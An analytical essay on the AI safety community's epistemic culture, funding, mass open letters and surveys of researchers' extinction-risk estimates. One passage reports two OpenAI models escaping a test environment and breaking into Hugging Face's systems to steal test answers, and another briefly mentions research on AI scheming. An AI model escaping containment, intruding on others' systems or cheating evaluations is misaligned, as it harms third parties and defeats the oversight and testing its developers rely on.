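Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton, was struck by how much money was reaching a group she had known as a graduate student in Berkeley. In 2022 she and her colleagues looked at who received grants from the FTX Future Fund, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's philanthropy. His company went bankrupt that November. They then studied how the community recruits people and produces knowledge, and published the results as *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024).

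The study is a qualitative description of an epistemic culture, a sociological term for the habits and institutions through which a group decides what it knows. Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". Their definition of that term requires shared values and methods of producing knowledge but, unlike Haas's, not recognised expertise, so the members aren't necessarily experts.

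They identify four mechanisms that hold the community together:

- **Online community-building.** People meet on web forums and get career advice. Ahmed told Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, a philosophy podcast, that newcomers also tend to read the same few books, including *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*.
- **Forecasting.** Members estimate when advanced AI will arrive and how likely catastrophe is.
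- **Research papers.** Authors often post these on the forums without peer review, and others build on them quickly.
- **Prize competitions.** A donor sets a question and pays for the best answers.

Their main claim is that this culture "fuses" moral convictions with claims to knowledge. Career advice is the clearest example of how that could happen. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. The importance of AI risk depends on a factual question, how probable a catastrophe is, and a moral one, how much weight to give people who may live centuries from now. Longtermists, who hold that the far future should be a leading moral concern, give those people a great deal of weight. A student who takes the ranking on trust has accepted an answer to both questions, possibly without noticing the moral one.

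This account of how beliefs spread is plausible, but it doesn't show that any of the beliefs are false. Researchers on algorithmic bias and climate change have moral convictions too. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so their study can't show whether research and moral conviction are more strongly mixed in AI safety. Ahmed describes most of her interviewees as "very earnest". Before the study, she had met people who wore effective altruism merchandise while saying they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community.

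Ahmed also complained to Hendrix about disclosure. Academics expect a scientist with funding from tobacco companies to declare it, but she said that in AI safety she and her colleagues had seen forum posts giving the opposite advice, such as "Let's just not mention that this is related to EA". If that is common, an outsider may mistake several connected organisations for independent ones and give their agreement too much weight.

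When someone posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the replies were mostly about how hard it was to read. Members have engaged more seriously with similar criticisms. Violet Hour, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, granted that people need particular values and assumptions to share 80,000 Hours' priorities, but added that the same goes for more conventional priorities. That is true of any ranking of the world's problems, but it leaves open whether people who share a moral goal check one another's factual claims less carefully. *Disciplined iconoclasm* concedes more to the critics. It quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's advice to "Publish, publish, publish" and recommends academic journals and conferences over heavy reliance on blogs and forums.

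### How separate are AI safety and AI ethics?

Researchers in AI ethics study harms such as biased hiring software and wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition. Some of them think extinction scenarios take money and attention away from these problems. In their 2026 paper *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI ethics and AI safety researchers work together.

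Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They narrowed these to 6,442 using lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, followed by a check with a language model. Each paper's score was the share of its matched terms that were safety terms, so 1 means pure safety and 0 pure ethics. About 45% of papers were pure safety, 46% pure ethics and 9.5% mixed. They then drew a network linking authors who had written a paper together, keeping only authors with at least two papers.

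The table compares their main results with those they got after randomly shuffling the "safety" and "ethics" labels, except for the first comparison, which follows from the two groups' similar shares of all collaborations.

| Measure | Found | Expected with random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Homophily: collaborations within one group | 83.1% | about 50% |
| Bridge concentration: shortest safety–ethics paths that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
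| The same for the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Reachability: safety–ethics pairs linked within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The first result is by far the strongest. Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile because so many run through a few people, but the shuffled networks look almost equally fragile. Most co-authorship networks have a few very prolific members, and removing them would damage the links between the two groups however the groups were labelled. The gap in reachability is real but modest.

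Even the 83.1% figure is hard to interpret. Just over half of the authors in the network had a mixed record, yet the published percentages add up only if every collaboration joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each to one side. Leaving them out would remove the people most likely to connect the fields. The study also counts work on making systems robust and secure as "safety", though much of it has nothing to do with extinction, and it doesn't cover preprints or forum posts.

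AI ethics and AI safety papers overlap more in subject than in authorship. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Ethics researchers wrote more about injustice and harms that have already happened, while safety researchers wrote more about risks from future capabilities. Both groups worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways of handling the divide: attacking the other side, ignoring it, sharing a venue without engaging with each other's arguments, and the one they favour, working on common problems while being open about remaining disagreements.

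If researchers mostly hear arguments from their collaborators, this separation would help explain why concern about extinction spread through some parts of AI research but very little through others. Co-authorship is only a rough guide to researchers' views, though, because a researcher can know an argument well and reject it.

### Did insularity help or hurt?

Being cut off from academia probably helped MIRI at the start. Kruel's respondents included several professors, and a young researcher who depended on people like them for a job would have been unwise to spend five years on superintelligence. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra told Transformer that academics were suspicious, as they would be of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". MIRI and its donors could ignore that reaction. The forum writer aog argues more generally in *aog's Shortform* that close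 "intellectual scenes" produce new ideas because their members share a framework in which odd proposals make sense.

Speed is another advantage. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Peer review in computer science isn't always worth the wait either, because some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews.

The drawbacks are easiest to see where outsiders already know the subject. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety reinvent existing methods for studying how models work internally because they don't engage with the field's conferences. Krueger's list of reasons safety researchers give for not publishing at such conferences includes "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Another group of researchers has compared work on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues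 its own goals, with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, which were also run by small groups of enthusiasts who often saw what they hoped to see.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) provides a little direct evidence on outside checking. Navaie looked for an independent replication, third-party audit or external test of the central claim in ten alignment papers and found none, though nine of the ten discussed their limitations properly. With so few papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Only one person coded the papers, and the pilot had no comparison group from the rest of AI research, where replication is also patchy.

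Insularity seems to have been more useful in 2011 than it is now. The danger then was that nobody would examine the argument at all. Governments now use the field's results to make decisions, so errors do more harm, and many outsiders can find them.

### What money can and can't explain

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer, of which it is the main funder. Through about the end of 2025, that spending averaged roughly $100 million a year, ten times Musk's 2015 donation.

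Governments now spend on a similar scale. Britain has committed about $159 million to its AI Security Institute and its predecessor taskforce, and about $74 million through the research agency ARIA. Canada has committed about $36.5 million and Australia about $19.7 million. Much of this pays for work on cyberattacks and other misuse, so not all of it is spending on existential risk. Ahmed told Overthink that philanthropies from this community had also helped to create grant pools of about $20 million at the US National Science Foundation.

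This funding explains a good deal about who has time to work on AI risk and a platform to speak from. It pays for the fellowships, conferences and policy posts, and it probably influences which problems researchers choose. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote about the fashion for one branch of interpretability: "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." People can take the money without sharing the donor's outlook. Some computer science professors used FTX grants to take a term off teaching and thought no more about where the money came from.

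Funding is a much worse explanation of what the leading scientists believe. Wiener gave his warning in 1960, when there were no such donors. Russell gave his in 2014, two years before Open Philanthropy granted $5.6 million to his research centre at Berkeley. Hinton was working for Google when a program that could explain jokes alarmed him. Donors generally look for people who already agree with them, so the fact that some worried scientists have grants is weak evidence that the grants made them worried.

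The effect on less famous researchers could be larger but is harder to measure. A student who enters the field through a paid fellowship, makes friends there and then works for an organisation with the same donor has several reasons to stay convinced of the risk. Nobody has compared such students over time with similar applicants who were turned down, although the MATS fellowship now rejects enough people to make this possible.

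## How is a mass statement put together, and what does a signature mean?

Few people who worry about AI resign over it or give long interviews explaining why. Most express their concern by signing a text that somebody else wrote. Campaigners have organised four especially prominent ones since 2023:

- the pause letter of March 2023;
- the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023;
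- the Statement on Superintelligence, launched on 22 October 2025;
- "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from employees of leading AI companies, published on 28 July 2026.

The signatories agreed to quite different things, and many of them disagreed with part of what they signed.

### From draft to signature count

Future of Life Institute staff wrote the pause letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the other signatories had no part in writing it and learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign. They could sign or decline, but they couldn't change the wording.

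AI companies had more influence over Pacing the Frontier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman as saying that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it.

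Organisers also have to check that the names are genuine. Someone shared the pause letter on social media before its release, and people maliciously added names to it. The Future of Life Institute checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a team review the names. It calls a signature "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the person or they have said publicly that they signed. The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

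Reported signature counts for the pause letter vary widely by date. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) put the total above 50,000 less than two months after the letter's publication. Four months later, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) gave it as "more than 30,000", and the institute now lists 31,810. Vetting may explain the drop.

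The Statement on Superintelligence had more than 15,000 signatures on its launch day, according to a Future of Life Institute press release. (The release is now dated March 2026, five months too late.) The institute's page for the statement later listed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, and the institute's current total is 134,015.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatory list on the day the letter was published, when it had 1,134 entries. The programmer Simon Willison later quoted a total of 1,324 from the letter itself. In the saved copy, 267 signatories, almost a quarter, are anonymous. Their support is closer to a survey answer than to an endorsement because they did not put their own names to the demand.

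### The drafter's trade-off

Anyone drafting a statement has to choose between a strong text and a long list of names. Suppose that a campaigner can approach 1,000 experts with one of three texts, and that everyone who accepts a stronger text also accepts the weaker ones. The numbers below are invented.

| Text | Experts who would sign | Signatories who think extinction should be a priority | Signatories who want a ban now |
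|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepare the tools" | 900 | 400 | 80 |
| "Treat extinction as a priority" | 400 | 400 | 80 |
| "Ban it now" | 80 | 80 | 80 |

If the campaigner collects 900 signatures for "prepare the tools" and tells a government that 900 experts want a ban, the claim is wrong about 820 of them. Telling a journalist that 900 experts think extinction should be a priority would be wrong about 500. Nobody could work out the true figures from the list, because the same 900 people might have signed even if none of them wanted a ban.

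A sceptic could make the opposite mistake with "ban it now". Only 80 people sign it, but of the 920 who refuse, 320 still think extinction should be a priority and 820 would prepare the tools.

Combining the three texts in one letter wouldn't help. If people sign only when they accept every line, the letter gets 80 signatures, because the least popular demand sets the limit. Real signatories are often less strict and will sign a text they mostly agree with. A long letter then loses fewer names, but each name is weaker evidence of support for any particular line.

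A signature therefore shows support for the words signed, at most. It can't show support for a stronger demand that the signatory never saw.

### What the four texts commit people to

| Text | Main claim | Demand | Drafting choice | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | AI that competes with humans can pose profound risks to society | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Many specific proposals, with the most extreme dangers put as questions | 31,810 people, from AI researchers to the general public |
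| Center for AI Safety statement | AI poses a risk of extinction | Make reducing that risk a global priority | One sentence and no policy | AI scientists, company heads and other public figures |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence is not yet known to be safe or to have public support | Prohibit its development until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | A firm demand with no plan for enforcing it | 134,015 people, including scientists, clergy, politicians and celebrities |
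| Pacing the Frontier | AI progress may outrun people's ability to understand or control it | Have the US government support international work on tools for pacing AI development | Prepare now and decide later whether to act | 1,324 employees of leading AI companies |

The pause letter is by far the longest. Besides the pause, its drafters asked for shared safety protocols with outside auditors, and for seven government measures ranging from watermarks on AI output to liability for harm. They were more careful about the dangers, asking whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". Someone can sign on to these questions without asserting that such minds are coming.

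The pause letter also left "more powerful than GPT-4" undefined. The institute's FAQs, published nine days after the letter's date, suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some amount of computation. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but two months later he signed the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement, which asked nothing specific of his company. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that this statement was hardly more nuanced.

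The Center for AI Safety wanted its one-sentence statement to make severe risks easier to discuss and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take them seriously. Common knowledge means that people know something and know that everyone else knows it. A worried researcher may keep quiet for fear of being the only one, and a public list of signatories removes that reason for silence.

Even a one-sentence statement left room for interpretation. The only AI risk in the sentence is extinction. Time reported that Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Twitter users that both near-term and long-term risks were within its scope, including bias and misinformation. He was describing the centre's position, which readers can't attribute to everyone who signed.

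The Statement on Superintelligence has a similar problem, because it isn't clear whether signatories endorsed only the demand or also the paragraph of context above it, which lists concerns from economic obsolescence to extinction. That paragraph describes superintelligence as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin's description in the press release required only "most cognitive tasks", a lower threshold that would make the prohibition start earlier. Russell, who signed, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but Tegmark spoke of banning superintelligence in the same press release.

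The signature totals don't show the trade-off. The call for a prohibition has four times as many signatures as the pause letter and about a hundred times as many as the 2026 letter, Pacing the Frontier. One reason is that anyone could sign the call for a prohibition, whereas only employees of certain companies could sign Pacing the Frontier.

The names of the signatories show the trade-off more clearly. Altman and Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's sentence, but Futurism's *Steves Unite* lists both among the notable names missing from the call for a prohibition. Amodei then signed Pacing the Frontier, and OpenAI endorsed it. Dean Ball publicly criticised the prohibition in 2025 and signed Pacing the Frontier nine months later as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. No Meta employees signed the 2023 sentence, but 62 were on the 2026 list on its first day.

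Wording can't explain all of this. AI improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, and some people changed their minds or their jobs. Musk signed the pause letter but not the later call for a prohibition, and by then he had his own AI company.

### Why people signed the pause letter

Struckman and Kupiec, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed, and wrote up the answers for a course there in spring 2023. They emailed the first 100 signatories whose addresses were public, plus nearly every early signatory with links to MIT, because they expected an email from an MIT address to get through. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through a form. The participants included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

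Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, didn't believe that anybody who signed would expect one. A few participants liked the idea, including the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, who thought it would be "a particularly wise decision" to give everybody a chance to breathe. But even they weren't very confident that it would happen.

Few agreed with the whole letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. An anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. The roboticist Benjamin Rosman also only partly agreed with it, but signed because "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

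What they wanted was attention, and they had three audiences in mind:

- **AI companies.** Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious in a race where slowing down alone would put them at a disadvantage.
- **Regulators.** Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but "Regulators will".
- **The public.** Baeza-Yates signed partly because the famous names already on the letter gave it "potential for public impact".

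Baeza-Yates's reason for signing suggests that existing signatures can attract more. The institute had collected hundreds of signatures from researchers and people in industry before publication, and he signed partly because of those names, even though he disagreed with the text.

Only a few of the interviewees were mainly concerned about existential risk. One was the software researcher James Koppel, who argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. "Doomsday is not upon us," said Vardi, who was more worried about "the clear and present danger". Most mentioned job losses, and others talked about misinformation, fraud, weapons and the power of a few large companies. Very few brought up the environment.

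Many of these concerns overlap with the argument for existential risk. Nearly everyone was troubled that developers don't understand how their own systems work. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, cited Wiener and worried that a system will optimise the objective its designers specified instead of the one they should have specified. He also signed the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction. Someone can accept much of the argument's second and third steps without expecting the outcome in the fourth.

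Struckman and Kupiec's sample is small, and they admit it is biased. They give no counts for most findings, so "almost none" and "a few" can't be turned into percentages. About three quarters of the people they emailed didn't take part, and those with reservations may have been keener than others to explain themselves. Most interviews took place a month or more after the letter came out, when a pause already looked unlikely, so some participants may have remembered being more sceptical than they were when they signed.

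Even so, the study is enough to refute the claim that everyone who signed wanted a six-month pause because they feared extinction. All the participants did agree that AI development was going too fast, and none thought the free market could handle it alone. The institute never claimed full agreement either, and it acknowledges in its FAQs that not all signatories "agree with us a hundred percent".

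### Wording a letter for company employees

Pacing the Frontier was harder to organise than the institute's 2023 effort. Its organisers wanted signatures from people whose employers were building the systems in question, and they wanted the US government to listen.

The letter came about a week after news of a security breach. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan calls the letter's language "notably careful and slightly vague".

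The letter opens with the hope that AI "could help create a dramatically better future", though this is not guaranteed. It then says that AI may soon automate AI research, and that there is a "real risk" that progress accelerates beyond human understanding or control. Society "may need the option to buy time", but no company or country wants to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary "technical and governance tools".

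Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, identified the main drafting choices in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*:

- The signatories ask for preparations and take no position on whether anyone should slow down now.
- They want to "pace" development. Earlier campaigners had used words such as "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown".
- They don't spell out how bad the outcome could be, and the word "extinction" does not appear.

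Mowshowitz also thinks a phrase about "building on work already underway" to monitor new models was there to connect the request to existing White House policy.

People could therefore sign the statement whether they thought a slowdown was urgent, premature or perhaps never necessary. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, wrote that having such tools would not settle "when, or whether, to use" them.

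Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, estimated what share of each company's employees had signed by the evening of 28 July. He searched the list of signatories for company names and took the number of employees from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Employees according to LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
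| All three | 4% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

These shares are rough, partly because LinkedIn counts depend on people keeping their profiles up to date. The list also gives most of the Google signatories' employer simply as Google. They include a security officer at Google Cloud, which isn't part of DeepMind, but 10,219 is far too few to be all of Google's employees, so DeepMind's true share may be below 1.9%.

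The ranking is probably right, since Anthropic's share is about three times OpenAI's. Senior researchers seem to have signed at a much higher rate than other employees, as Mowshowitz noted. The shares don't establish whether the signatories speak for their colleagues, and a low share doesn't mean that everyone else refused.

Seventy of the first 1,134 signatories left public comments, which give some idea of how much people who signed the same text disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", and Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wanted to be able to enact an "indefinite ban" at short notice. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing "could do more harm than good" without proper care, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. Grace Atwood of Anthropic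 said that slowing down only means moving more effort into safety, not slowing the pace of research.

Signatories also disagreed about who should act. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, even before the government got involved. Lauren Deason of Meta had just signed a request for the tools to pace AI, but she wrote that "much more clarity will be needed" on what the ability to do so means.

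The signatories hold a similar range of views. They include Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September and accused AI firms of recklessness, and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who hoped the new governance tools would not be "expansive or excessive".

### Is vague wording a fault?

In 2025, Ball objected to the Statement on Superintelligence because its signatories hadn't said how a prohibition would work. He thought any concrete version "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcing it would take a global body with essentially unchecked power. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* recounts the argument that followed.

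The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a vague statement of values is a reasonable first step, because it shows that people care and others can then work out specific plans. Tegmark said that campaigners had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered, correctly, that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, which weakens the comparison. People in the 19th century could imagine inspecting a factory, but it is still hard to say how an inspector could tell that a company was about to create superintelligence.

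Ball said he would have kept quiet about a statement that people should never build superintelligence. He objected to the condition that someone first show it to be safe, because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under that rule. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he had assumed the drafters included the condition to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have stayed silent. But if Ball was right about himself, a clause meant as a concession can put people off, so drafters can't assume that softer wording always gets more support.

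In 2026 Soares, the president of MIRI, went through Pacing the Frontier clause by clause and concluded that it was "decent by the standards of 2024" but still played down the danger. His main example was the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected the public would take it to mean problems like the Hugging Face breach, while signatories would have in mind machines that improve themselves, escape control and crowd humanity out. He also thought "security measures" and "strengthen oversight" made the problem sound solvable by ordinary methods.

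Soares compared the signatories to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or a very large chance of collapsing. Nobody, he argued, would forgive them for opening a joint statement by saying that the bridge could help create "dramatically better commutes".

Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase about emerging risks is "maximally ambiguous on purpose", but thinks the drafters were right. He believes the letter could not have been stronger without losing signatories, and that a list of senior people from rival companies was worth more than blunter language. He also sees agreement on modest measures as a start, after which people can argue about whether they are enough.

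Soares suggested asking for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred that sentence to the real one, but expected that many signatories would have refused to sign if it included the word "stop". He is probably right that the word would have reduced the number of signatures, given how many of the comments are hedged. But he doesn't estimate by how much, so it's impossible to say whether the softer wording gained enough signatures to justify it.

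A strong text can also harm people who never signed it. Mowshowitz declined to sign the pause letter but was glad at first that it existed. He now thinks he was wrong to be glad, because critics have used the letter for years to claim that anyone who worries about advanced AI must have wanted a pause in 2023. He also says the letter weakened the effect of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement.

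Soares's charge is most convincing where the same words would lead the public and the signatories to different beliefs about the danger. A signatory who privately thinks there is a serious chance of extinction, and knows readers will think of hacking, has let them underestimate the danger. The charge is weaker against the letter's demand, because asking for tools to be ready in case they are needed is clear enough, and the disagreements in the comments are mostly about what should happen afterwards. Soares said he was glad the statement existed, and he had signed the 2025 statement even though he would have worded it differently.

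Vagueness can also make signatories seem to want more than they asked for. On 4 August 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a US congressman, said he supported the letter because recent incidents showed the need for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI", according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). The letter contains no request for mandatory rules. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wrote in her comment that she wanted binding regulation immediately, while Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his own endorsement "conflicted" because he was wary of how governments might use AI. Gottheimer could have quoted either of them accurately, but neither view is in the text that more than 1,300 people signed.

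## Do the people who sign speak for their field?

A list of signatures leaves out everyone who refused, didn't bother or never saw the text. Finding out what AI researchers in general think requires a survey sent to thousands of them, whatever their views. Two teams have run such surveys, and their headline results seem to conflict. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, found that the median researcher puts the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. A team at University College London (UCL) found that only 3% of researchers name existential risk as their greatest worry.

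### The AI Impacts survey

In October 2023 AI Impacts emailed everyone it could find who had published in 2022 in any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results, and a journal published a revised version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in October 2025.

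Respondents had to imagine AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. They gave the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", a median of 5% and an average of 9%. About 58% gave it at least 5%, and one in ten gave it at least 25%.

Each person also got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random.

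| What is the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment... | People | Median | Average | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from future AI advances? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| from human inability to control future advanced AI? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| from future AI advances within the next 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The median answer was 5% for extinction from AI in general but 10% for extinction from losing control of AI, which looks odd because the second is included in the first. The medians exaggerate the difference because people tend to answer in round numbers. Slightly under half of respondents gave 10% or more on the general question, and slightly over half did on the question about control, which was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The averages are much higher than the medians because a minority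 gave very high numbers.

Unlike Bengio, the field as a whole did not become more alarmed as its timelines shortened after ChatGPT came out. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the share of researchers who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, although AI Impacts had added four venues in between. Over the same period, researchers' forecast for when AI would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

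These figures are now dated. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon", and it had not published them by late March 2026.

### The University College London survey

In June and July 2024, the UCL team wrote to 99,516 people, chosen at random from people with recent AI papers on a large preprint server. It did not pay them. The team first published a report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) then presented the results about risk, based on 4,260 completed surveys.

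The result that drew the most attention comes from the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" A researcher read the 3,718 answers and sorted them into up to three categories each. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) cited existential risk, and 4.0% gave answers that fell under "alignment and control", meaning worries about whether AI will share human values or stay under human control.

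The ranking depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. Existential risk and alignment together account for up to 7.4% of answers, slightly more than jobs, and the team had small separate categories for disempowerment, advanced AI and unspecified fears about safety. But merging categories also increases the share for other concerns, since nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some kind of misuse or overuse. Under any grouping, most researchers wrote about something other than losing control of AI.

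In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, calls the findings a corrective to media hype. Karanam also accepts that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group is worried about alignment.

### How both results can be true

A researcher could think AI has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity and also be certain that fake videos will distort the next election. She would write "5%" in the AI Impacts survey. In the UCL survey, which has room for only one worry, she would write "fake videos". Both answers would be honest, and each team could count her towards its headline finding.

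The same thing can happen across a whole field. Suppose 100 researchers take both surveys and answer in the proportions the two teams found. In the first survey, 58 give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. In the second, about seven write about existential risk or alignment. Even if all seven are among the 58, the other 51 see at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes but worry most about something else.

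The AI Impacts data support the same conclusion. When Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of the respondents about 11 possible problems over the next 30 years, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other problem. In another survey of AI scientists, by Luye Bao and colleagues, the largest group (41%) saw both high risks and high benefits in AI.

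There is some tension between the two results. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people means 400 million deaths on average, and it is strange to believe that and worry more about fake videos. Perhaps people worry more about harms that are near and likely, or perhaps many respondents wrote "5%" to mean "I can't rule it out" and had never thought through what it implied. The UCL result is some evidence for the second explanation, so the 5% is better read as a sign that researchers don't dismiss the risk than as a considered estimate of its size.

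### The quarrel over methods

The UCL and AI Impacts teams have criticised each other's surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues say that AI Impacts framed its survey "in ways that undermine the value of its findings". Katja Grace, who leads that survey, had already argued in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of 31 October 2025 that UCL's methods appeared worse "in most relevant ways".

Grace compares the 15% response rate of the AI Impacts survey with 4% for UCL's, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for UCL's. Both UCL figures are right, but they count different things. Of the people UCL invited, 7.6% started the survey, 5.3% finished it and 4.3% were included in the analysis. The team excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys because the consent box wasn't ticked. Grace's 15% counts everyone who answered any question, as a share of the addresses that worked. As a share of all addresses emailed,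 about 14% of people started the AI Impacts survey and about 8% started UCL's, so AI Impacts did better, but by less than Grace's comparison suggests.

Grace also complained that UCL's choice of whom to survey was not transparent. The 2026 paper largely resolves this by listing the four subject categories and the dates the team used. AI Impacts contacted people who had published in a selective venue, while UCL also included scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it. AI Impacts is therefore the better guide to specialists in building AI, and UCL to the wider research community. Both samples underrepresent people from industry. About three quarters of UCL's respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and industry researchers were only 61% as likely as average to respond to AI Impacts.

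O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because doing so treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but thinks they are still useful, because people had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. Governments also have to base decisions on some guess about the future, and she would rather they used the guesses of people who know the technology.

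The wording of a survey question affects the answers. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task, the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When it asked about every occupation, the even-chance date was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this 69-year gap as an example of how much expert surveys depend on phrasing. In another study, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of rare events such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that AI researchers make the same mistake, because someone who meant 0.0001% would probably write 0% or 1%, not 5%.

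UCL's question asks for "one thing", so it leaves out people's other worries. It also asks what "most worries you", which measures what is on people's minds, not what they think is likely.

O'Donovan and colleagues point out that the organisation behind the AI Impacts survey focuses on existential risk, and press critics have accused it of overstating the danger, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please donors, and that much of it goes to respondents to make the sample less biased. This reply is reasonable but not decisive, since people who already share their donors' outlook don't need an incentive to favour it. O'Donovan's UCL team also has an outlook, since it criticises AI safety research for putting speculative risks ahead of immediate ones and urges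 policymakers to concentrate on risks that already concern the public. For both surveys, the published wording and numbers are a better guide to bias than the researchers' motives.

Nonresponse is the most serious problem for both surveys. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a reader called lilly suggested that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey.

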